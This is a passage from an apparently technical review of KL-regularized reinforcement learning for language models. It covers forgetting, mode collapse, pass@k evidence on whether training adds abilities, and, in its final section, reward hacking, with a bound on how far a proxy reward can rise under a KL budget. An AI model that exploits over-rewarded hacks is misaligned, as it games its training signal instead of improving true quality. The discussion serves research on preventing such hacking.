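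To isolate this effect, they ran SFT on the successful responses from GRPO runs, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on programming, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The gap barely changed when the data also included problems for which every sampled answer had been correct. Solved problems dropping out of GRPO's training signal therefore can't be the only cause.

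Their remedy is to store successful responses and keep training on them by maximum likelihood alongside GRPO, prioritizing problems with low recent success rates. For Qwen3-8B-Base, this replay cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. It reduced the loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was a set of arithmetic puzzles, where ordinary GRPO soon stopped learning, so there was little to forget. Replay still raised accuracy there from 31.8% to 58.6%, because it kept training the policy on solutions it had almost stopped sampling.

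Shen and colleagues also tested an ordinary KL penalty. On mathematics, it limited learning and left more unrecovered loss than replay did. The reference is a problem here as well as the prompts, because a penalty that pulls the policy toward the base model can't preserve solutions the model learned later. On programming, the base model could already solve most problems at least once in 64 attempts. A stronger penalty preserved most of that ability and reduced forgetting, but the model learned much less than with replay.

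## Does the geometry explain mode collapse?

The geometry explains only some mode collapse, the loss of variety among a model's responses to the same prompt. The exponential tilt can be narrow, mainly when β is small and equally good responses receive different rewards. When they receive equal rewards, the tilt keeps their relative probabilities, so any loss of variety among them has another cause. Researchers have also blamed the network, which may be unable to represent the tilt, and the reverse KL, which is said to concentrate on a few modes of its target.

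### Small reward gaps

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argued that the usual objective asks for a narrow distribution, so that even perfect training would produce one. They compared two outputs under the tilt:

log [π_β(y_1) / π_β(y_2)] = log [π0(y_1) / π0(y_2)] + (r(y_1) − r(y_2)) / β

If the base model gives two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.01, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward output becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. They use a reward gap of 0.1, for which the factor exceeds 10^43.

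Gaps this small can easily come from errors in a reward model. Suppose these errors give equally good responses scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.05, the tilt raises the average score of these responses by two standard deviations and produces a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model, the same as keeping only one response in seven. At β = 0.02, the divergence is 12.5 nats, equivalent to keeping one in 270,000.

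When rewards and base probabilities both differ, β determines which output is more probable after training. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two outputs rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the first was 6.7 times as probable as the second under the base model, a log-probability difference of 1.9 nats. The formula predicts that the two are equally probable at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and in the trained policy the more probable output did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. According to the formula, the second output is 1.8 times as probable as the first at β = 0.1, 22 times at β = 0.05 and ten billion times at β = 0.01. Both outputs therefore keep a reasonable share of the probability only if β is not too small.

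As shown earlier, the tilt keeps the base model's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by construction, because the rarer answer stays rare however long training continues. But the base model was already just as lopsided. The result explains why RLVR doesn't add variety among correct answers, but it doesn't explain why that variety declines. In the five-output example, entropy falls from 1.57 nats in the base model to 1.05 in the filtered model, entirely because incorrect outputs are removed.

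### Typicality bias

Human preferences may turn the base model's imbalances into larger ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that raters favor familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues used the base model's log probability as a measure of familiarity and wrote the reward as

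r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π0(y)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the formula for the tilt gives

π_β(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among responses of equal true quality, the tilt now raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. Probability shifts from rare responses to common ones.

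To measure α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical response had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α to be 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

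With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. In the five-output example, the filtered model gives the three correct outputs probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. Raising the base probabilities to the power 6.7 changes these to 0.4%, 79% and 21%.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect for long responses, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average log-likelihood per token, the exponent for a response of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ), which is only 1.03 for 200 tokens at β = 0.1. If the base model's log probabilities for two such responses differ by 50 nats, the odds between them still change by a factor of about 4. The scale of the helpfulness ratings may also differ from that of a trained reward model. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for the direction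 of the bias than for its size.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence on preference data and notes that collecting more comparisons would not remove typicality bias, because the bias comes from the raters rather than from sampling error. Typicality bias can't explain collapse in RLVR, however, since an automatic check gives a familiar proof and an unusual one the same reward.

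### Changing the target

If the target is too narrow, developers can choose another one. GX-Chen and colleagues proposed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes only the rewards. In each batch, the algorithm treats responses with rewards of at least τ as good, and picks as its anchor z the good response that is most probable under the base model. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

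r(z) + β log [π0(z) / π0(y)]

The bonus for a rare response exactly offsets its lower base probability, so tilting the base distribution by the new rewards makes all good responses equally likely.

In the five-output example at β = 0.5, the anchor is the second output. MARA raises the first output's reward from 1 to 1.39 and the third's from 1 to 1.10, so each of the three correct outputs ends with a probability of 30.2%. The success rate is 90.7%, at a KL divergence of 0.431 nats from the base model. An ordinary tilt reaches the same success rate at 0.384 nats. By design, MARA produces a more even distribution instead of the one closest to the base model. The inverse-probability method of Sinha and colleagues involves a similar trade-off. They argue that, under their method, the KL penalty isn't needed to prevent collapse and only sets how far the policy returns to the base model's preferences.

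An even distribution is an odd goal for long text, because padded or clumsy versions of a correct answer vastly outnumber concise ones. MARA needs either a reward that distinguishes concise versions from padded or clumsy ones, or training that stops before the policy finds many of the padded or clumsy ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

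Both numbers earned the same reward, so under the tilt every ordinary run should have ended with the base model's odds between them. Instead, most collapsed to 1 and some to 2. That pattern fits the plain gradient's tendency to amplify whichever correct output is ahead, combined with chance differences between runs. MARA may have helped by counteracting this tendency as well as by changing the target.

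The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten responses to each of a set of open-ended questions. A separate reward model scored their quality. RLOO is a policy gradient method that compares each response with the others in its group. "Distinct responses" estimates how many of the ten differ in substance.

| Model | Quality | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
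|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best quality and the most distinct responses, although the standard errors in the last column are about 0.25. It did not restore semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the responses are in meaning. All four trained models scored lower than the base model on this measure.

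In a third test, models designed molecules using at most 10,000 reward evaluations. On one of the two tasks, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but its molecules were no more varied in structure than the standard method's.

### When the network cannot represent the target

A network's limits could also cause collapse, even if the target is varied. Dymetman bases this explanation on the two imperfect policies compared earlier, a varied one that succeeds 93% of the time and a narrow one that succeeds 98%.

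The narrow policy's success rate is 0.05 higher, but it is 0.78 nats further from the base model, so the objective favors it only when β is below about 0.064. Once β is small enough, any advantage in success rate outweighs any finite loss of variety. The filtered model would beat both policies, so the choice is among policies like these two only when the network can't represent it.

Dymetman argues that this choice arises in language models because narrow policies are easier to represent. To repeat one correct response, a model only has to learn the next token at each position along a single path. To match the filtered model, it must adjust its probabilities at every branching point according to how often each branch leads to success. Researchers have proved that for some simple checks and some autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, no model of the same kind can match the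 filtered model.

He illustrated the argument with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The base model produced valid sequences about 35% of the time. The policy was a bigram model, which chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it could not directly check the rule. Gradient ascent on the exact objective, starting from the base model, gave these results:

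| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At small β, the trained policy was at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, although a bigram model can get within about 0.37. Dymetman concludes that the objective drove the policy away from the best approximation available. But a closer approximation can have a low success rate. The bigram model with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model succeeds only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model.

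The bigram restriction also explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so a policy that is always valid can use each middle token in only one sequence. It can therefore produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. A policy that copies its first token twice always succeeds, and it can divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. It has the same success rate as a policy that always produces 000 but a lower KL from the base model, so its objective is higher at every β. The drop from three sequences to one must come from the gradient ascent, which failed to find the best bigram policy.

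Another of Dymetman's experiments supports the same conclusion. When he removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. He calls the link between limited networks and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. It is hard to test for large language models because the best policy they can represent is unknown.

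### Does the reverse KL seek modes?

In the earlier two-mode model, the direction of the KL affected the optimum only when the policy could not match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues found the same in a simulation with two peaks. A single bell curve settled on one peak under the reverse KL, but a policy with a separately adjustable probability for each outcome reproduced both peaks under either direction. Mode seeking at the optimum can therefore explain collapse only when the policy cannot match the target.

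*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the policy will collapse to one mode among the high-reward responses even with a KL penalty. It infers this from the fact that policy gradient methods minimize the reverse KL to a tilted target. The collapse doesn't follow for a flexible network, because the reverse KL is zero only when the policy equals the tilted target. A policy that has dropped an acceptable response can still improve its objective by restoring that response.

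The improvement may be tiny, however. In the five-output example, a policy that always gives the second output has a divergence from the base model 0.82 nats above the filtered model's. Restoring the other two correct outputs therefore raises the objective by 0.82β, which is 0.41 at β = 0.5 but only 0.0008 at β = 0.001. At the smaller β, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the success rate affects the objective as much as restoring both outputs. The optimal policy still gives varied outputs, but sampling noise can easily hide so weak an incentive. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the success rate dominates the gradient of the reverse KL to the tilt as β shrinks.

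Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward one doesn't make training mode-covering. The objective E_π[r] − β KL(π0‖π) is maximized by π(y) = βπ0(y)/(c − r(y)), as derived earlier for GRPO's usual penalty. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the base model's ratio. With unequal rewards, the optimum narrows more slowly than the exponential tilt. For two outputs that are equally likely under the base model, with rewards of 1 and 0.99 and β = 0.001, the odds favoring the higher-reward output are about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the tilt.

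Nor does this objective fit the policy to any fixed target by forward KL, as GX-Chen and colleagues prove. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) is r(y) + βπ0(y)/π(y). If training minimized KL(h‖π) for a target h, the corresponding derivative would be h(y)/π(y). Setting the two equal, up to a constant k that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, gives

h(y) = βπ0(y) + (r(y) + k) π(y)

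Unless the reward is constant, h depends on the current policy, so the "target" changes as the policy changes. The reward-weighted SFT described earlier is a true forward-KL fit to the tilt. Methods that fine-tune a model on the best of its own responses approximate it.

### Training with other divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether a different divergence preserves more variety. Their target was the filtered model π*, and they used the family of α-divergences:

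D_α = [1 − Σ_y π(y)^α π*(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

This α is unrelated to the typicality weight. As α approaches 0, D_α becomes the forward KL from the filtered model, KL(π*‖π). As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the reverse KL, which is infinite for any policy that sometimes fails. For α between 0 and 1, D_α is finite and training can minimize it directly.

In practice, the method gives each correct response a reward of (π*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10, and each incorrect response −1. At α = 0.25, a correct response gets 7 if the policy produces it one sixteenth as often as the filtered model does, and 0 if the two produce it equally often. At α = 0.999, it gets almost exactly 0 in both cases, so the method rewards correctness without encouraging variety.

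They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They used about 10,000 problems for training and 200 for testing. The table gives pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
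| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Lower values of α generally preserved more coverage but made single attempts less accurate. The setting α = 0.96 looks like the best compromise, but α = 0.97 solved 9 fewer of the 200 problems than it did (4.5 points), so some of the variation is probably noise.

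Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that diversity loss comes from the divergence and the network's limits, not from the target. Their GRPO results complicate this, because adding a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1 raised pass@256 from 81.0% to 87.0%, within three problems of the best result for any α. So a reverse-KL method can keep most of the coverage, although this one raised pass@1 by only 5.4 points.

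The penalized model was also far from its target on the test problems. At β = 0.1, as calculated earlier, the tilt would almost always solve even a problem that the base model solves only 1% of the time. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the path of training than about its optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. They suggest raising α gradually during training and checking whether the final model keeps its extra variety. If it did, the path would matter, and if not, the optimum would.

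Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, kept the reward objective and changed the penalty. Their method, DPH-RL, computes a divergence such as the forward KL on samples from the initial policy. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and in writing database queries, and it prevented forgetting on other kinds of task. These samples keep the model training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing. Li and colleagues attribute the maintained coverage to this continual reference to the initial policy, so part of the benefit may come from replaying these samples and not from the shape of the divergence.

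*Beyond Mode Collapse* also proposes a remedy, DMPO, which approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled responses. It moves the policy's relative probabilities in the group toward those of the reward-based target. A group sampled from the policy can't include a solution the policy has stopped producing, so such a method has to preserve variety while the policy still produces it.

More coverage isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for teaching mathematics to Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It suggests this was because the forward KL kept the entropy higher than mathematical reasoning needs.

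### Diversity before and after tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, compares the similarity among a model's outputs with the similarity among samples from the distribution it should match. The outputs were too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and SFT could bring them closer to the target from either side. This supports the view that the target distribution matters most. It also shows that the networks could represent more varied distributions than they produced before SFT.

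Collapse can be extreme in models tuned to follow instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models should have chosen evenly among several options, but more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts the gap in log probability exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. A sampling temperature of 2 would halve a 14-nat gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

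The paper traces the failure to instruction-targeted post-training. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, since an even choice among a few options only requires nearly equal scores for a few tokens. The tilt could produce a gap of 14 nats between options that are equally likely under the base model only if their rewards differed by 14β. That difference is 0.7 at β = 0.05, which would be a large error for a reward model, but only 0.014 at β = 0.001.

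Reward gaps can't explain the loss of diversity in Kruszewski and colleagues' proofs, because every valid proof earned the same reward. The entropy of the premises (the earlier theorems a proof cites) fell from 4.14 nats in the base model to 2.60 after GRPO without a KL penalty, and the entropy of the proof commands fell from 2.81 to 1.64. Part of the decline may come from dropping failed approaches. But on one problem they examined closely, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof all 16 times. Without a KL penalty, training had no tilted target distribution, so a gradient that favors likelier outputs explains this result more directly than a narrow target does.

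The size of the loss of diversity also depends on the measure. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment on open-ended questions, GRPO reduced semantic diversity by 12% but increased the variety of word sequences by 20%. The number of distinct responses barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues asked 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 models from successive stages of training to continue poems, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. The diversity score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so each stage of fine-tuning roughly halved it. Some of the first drop may be an improvement, because a pretrained model's continuations can also differ by going off topic.

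Neither the reverse KL nor bias in preference ratings can explain the drop after SFT, because SFT minimizes a forward KL and came before any training on preferences. A narrow set of demonstrations, or overfitting to them, could explain it. DPO's target is the tilted distribution, so reward gaps and typicality bias are both plausible causes of the second drop. The mode-seeking argument applies poorly to DPO, which fits recorded choices by maximum likelihood rather than minimizing a reverse KL. However, the experiment doesn't isolate typicality bias, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare training on biased and unbiased preferences.

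They also found that the tuned model could still produce much of the lost variety. When they asked for five continuations together with the probability of each, diversity stayed around 30% after every stage of tuning, nearly three times the score for an ordinary request after DPO. This is evidence against limited capacity as the main cause of the collapse. The tilt reweights the responses to each prompt separately, so a model can collapse on a request for one poem and still give varied answers to a request for five.

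## Can a projection give a model abilities it lacked?

A single projection only changes the probabilities of responses that the base model can already produce. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so this restriction doesn't by itself rule out any response. In practice, though, training must sample a successful response before it can make that response more likely. Repeated rounds of training, partial rewards and transfer between prompts can make very rare successes likely enough to sample.

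### The cost of a rare output

Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p. A policy that almost always solves it, like the filtered model, must have a KL divergence of about log(1/p) from the base model. The table compares success rates of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence for near-certain success | 4.6 nats | 20.7 nats |
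| β at which the tilt succeeds half the time | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| Average number of samples to reach a success | 100 | 1 billion |
| Chance that 16 samples include a success | 15% | 1 in 62 million |
| Chance that 512 samples include a success | 99.4% | 1 in 2 million |

The rarer success takes ten million times as many samples to find, but requires only 4.5 times the divergence. Over a 1,000-token solution, 20.7 nats averages about 0.02 nats per token. At β = 0.04, the exact tilt would solve even this problem 98.6% of the time. The KL penalty therefore permits the new ability, and the difficulty is in finding successful responses by sampling. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the computation such a search needs, which depends on how much probability the base model gives to good responses.

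### Pass@k under an exact tilt

A model that solves a problem with probability s has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a correctness reward, the tilt never lowers s. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tilt therefore can't lower pass@k at any k.

For example, the tilt at β = 0.25 raises a success rate from 0.1% to 5.2%. Pass@100 rises from 9.5% to 99.5%, but pass@5,000 rises only from 99.3% to almost exactly 100%. By this geometry, the base model's pass@k on the training problems should come close to the trained model's at large k but never exceed it.

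### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on pass@k as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

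They concluded that the base model limits what an RLVR model can do. The geometry supports this only in part. A tilt reweights the base model's outputs, but it would not have removed the ability to solve problems that the base model could solve. Those losses must come from how training departs from the tilt or from how training generalizes to new problems.

For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. This kind of supervised training needs no search, because the data already contain responses the base model would rarely produce.

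In the ProRL project (2025), NVIDIA researchers responded to this pessimism. They suspected that earlier runs had covered too few subjects and stopped too early, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on a mixture that included mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

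Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, then checked which questions each model could solve at least once, usually in thousands of attempts. Of 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version and its base model both solved 2,388. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the base model alone solved another 175. In all eight pairs of models they studied, the trained model lost more questions than it gained, although the margins were small for the two 14-billion-parameter models (23 lost against 8 gained, and 23 against 16).

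Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and we run the same model twice for 8,192 attempts each, one run will solve the question and the other won't 47% of the time. Chance produces gains and losses equally often, so it can't explain the imbalance of 175 against 48, but a single newly solved question is weak evidence of a new ability.

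Results on individual puzzles were more varied:

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring hard graphs | 12% | 96% | 100% (k = 2,048) | 100% |
| Coloring 20-vertex graphs | 0% | 88% | 90% (k = 4,096) | 100% |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1% | 4% | 57% (k = 2,048) | 68% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% (k = 1,024) | 30% |

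The results on 20-vertex graphs show that the dispute is partly about what "ability" means. Anyone who used the two models would say that ProRL added an ability, since the base model almost never succeeds in one attempt. Judged by pass@4,096, ProRL mostly made an existing ability reliable.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@k shows that a model produces accepted answers at a rate of roughly 1/k or more. It doesn't show that anyone could use them, because picking out one correct answer among thousands requires a way to check them. Failure at large k is also inconclusive. If all 8,192 attempts fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 0.037%, which doesn't rule out a rate of one in a billion. Yue's and Wu's teams also both used a sampling rule that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold about 5% of the probability,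 so some responses that the model could produce without this rule could never appear in their tests.

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k when answers are short. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would give a pass@1,024 of 64%. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose guesses vary more is more likely to hit the right number by accident. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every comparison, which would make lucky guesses less likely.

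Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR version. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model now led at every k up to 1,024. On easier tests the difference was small, and on Minerva the trained model did not improve.

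Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole dispute. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, and found correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They could check only a handful of AIME problems. They also found that base models overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Kruszewski and colleagues saw the same pattern in Lean proofs, which are equally hard to guess, after GRPO without a penalty.

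### Evidence from 2026

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the drop in pass@k to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Its remedy raised pass@1 mostly by keeping the model able to solve these problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar losses. It sorted problems by how many of eight sampled answers were correct and trained on one group at a time. Training on problems where none of the eight was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on problems with higher success rates could lower it, with progressively larger declines.

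The same study found that some problems the base model had failed to solve became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence, because the base model would also have solved some of them if it had tried again. The comparison between groups doesn't have this weakness, and it suggests that much of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems the model has already learned.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities when the model can use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions by searching documents. On 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues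 conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the model's abilities. However, if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least five of the six would be gains 11% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, there were three gains and three losses.

Their comparison with SFT on the same training questions is more convincing. The GRPO model solved nine two-search questions that the SFT model failed, and the SFT model solved only one that the GRPO model failed. SFT doesn't always reduce coverage, though. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, it maintained or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, whereas a variant of GRPO reduced coverage on four.

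Differences in the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Yue, Wen and Wu's teams compared models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results describe particular models and training methods and don't set limits on current systems.

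### Resetting the reference

During a long run, developers can replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, as ProRL did periodically. If every round reaches the exact tilt for the same reward, each round multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). After n rounds, the policy is the same one that a single tilt of the original model would produce with a penalty of β/n.

On the one-in-a-billion problem at β = 0.2, the success rate is only 0.3% after three rounds, but it reaches 33% after four and 98.6% after five. No round moves the policy more than 1.25 nats from that round's reference, yet the final policy is 20.4 nats from the original model. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

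Resets therefore remove the limit that a fixed β places on the total change. They don't make rare successes easier to find, since the first round still has to find one that occurs once in a billion samples. They also don't move an exact policy off the curve of tilts unless the reward or the training problems change between rounds.

Drawing more samples helps with the search. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training ProRL's model after 3,000 steps, when its progress had stalled. With the original 16 samples per problem, performance on mathematics eventually declined, but with 512 it kept improving. The paper also analyzes a single idealized update, in which sampled tokens always increase the total probability of correct tokens. Unsampled tokens can reduce that total, but this effect shrinks as the number of samples grows.

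### Partial rewards

Suppose a solution has nine steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem once in a billion attempts, so a reward for complete solutions is almost always zero, but a reward for the number of correct steps differs among the responses in almost any group of samples. A tilt toward this second reward can raise the success rate of each step to 90%, which raises the success rate on the whole problem to 39%.

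This policy is still a projection, but for a different reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is 15.8 nats, while a tilt toward complete solutions reaches the same success rate with 7.4. Training can find the higher-divergence policy because partial successes are common.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles in a programming language they adapted from a video game. The model had to write programs that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, and GRPO with a reward for fully correct programs made no progress.

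The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. Progress soon stalled with under 1% of programs fully correct, but those successes were enough to switch back to the all-or-nothing reward. Little changed for about 450 more steps, then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family. On a harder family, partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

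The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 0.02%, but not necessarily zero. The result therefore doesn't contradict the view that training reweights existing outputs. It does show that a model can go from no observed successes to near-perfect performance.

### Transfer between prompts

The exact tilt treats each prompt separately, but a network shares parameters between prompts. In the nine-step example, a model could practice single steps on short problems, which it solves 10% of the time, and then apply the improvement to long problems it has never solved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities in RLVR this way. The chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length, so a modest improvement in each step can make a long solution much more likely.

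For example, *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on the pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

Transfer depends on how the tasks are related. Sun and colleagues found that practice on puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the family it had been unable to solve, which also involved finding patterns, while practice on similarly difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

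Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills that it has only used separately. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part calculations to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen two-part examples in SFT. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on problems that chained four operations on text. Supervised practice brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

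Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring how often the model produces complete solutions before training and how well it performs each component skill on its own. If both are high, reinforcement learning should mainly make success more reliable. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them, it may need examples or partial rewards. If it lacks the skills, developers should teach those first. In tests on three small language models, some checkpoints performed every component skill reliably but failed to improve because training never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice in combining the skills made reinforcement learning effective.

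## Does staying close to the base model prevent reward hacking?

Staying close to the base model limits how far a proxy reward can rise, but it doesn't ensure that true quality rises too. If the base model already produces a hack once in a thousand responses, a policy can produce it almost every time while its KL divergence from the base model stays under 7 nats. The KL penalty protects best against errors that are very rare under the base model and only slightly over-rewarded.

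### How much reward a KL budget allows

Mroueh's bound, that no policy can raise its average reward by more than σ√(2 KL), applies when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model with scale σ. This means that for every number t,

log E_0[exp(t(r − E_0[r]))] ≤ t²σ²/2

where E_0 is the average over the base model's responses. A normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies it with σ = 1/2.

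The bound follows from the fact that the penalized objective never exceeds β log Z. Rearranging this gives, for any policy and any positive β,

gain ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β log E_0[exp((r − E_0[r])/β)] ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + σ²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it equals σ√(2 KL). No training algorithm can exceed this limit, which depends only on the tails of the reward under the base model.

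A KL budget of 2 nats therefore allows the proxy reward to rise by at most two of its standard deviations. A bound of the same form limits changes in true quality in both directions, so quality could also fall by up to two of its own standard deviations. Neither bound requires quality to rise when the proxy reward does.

### Best-of-n sampling

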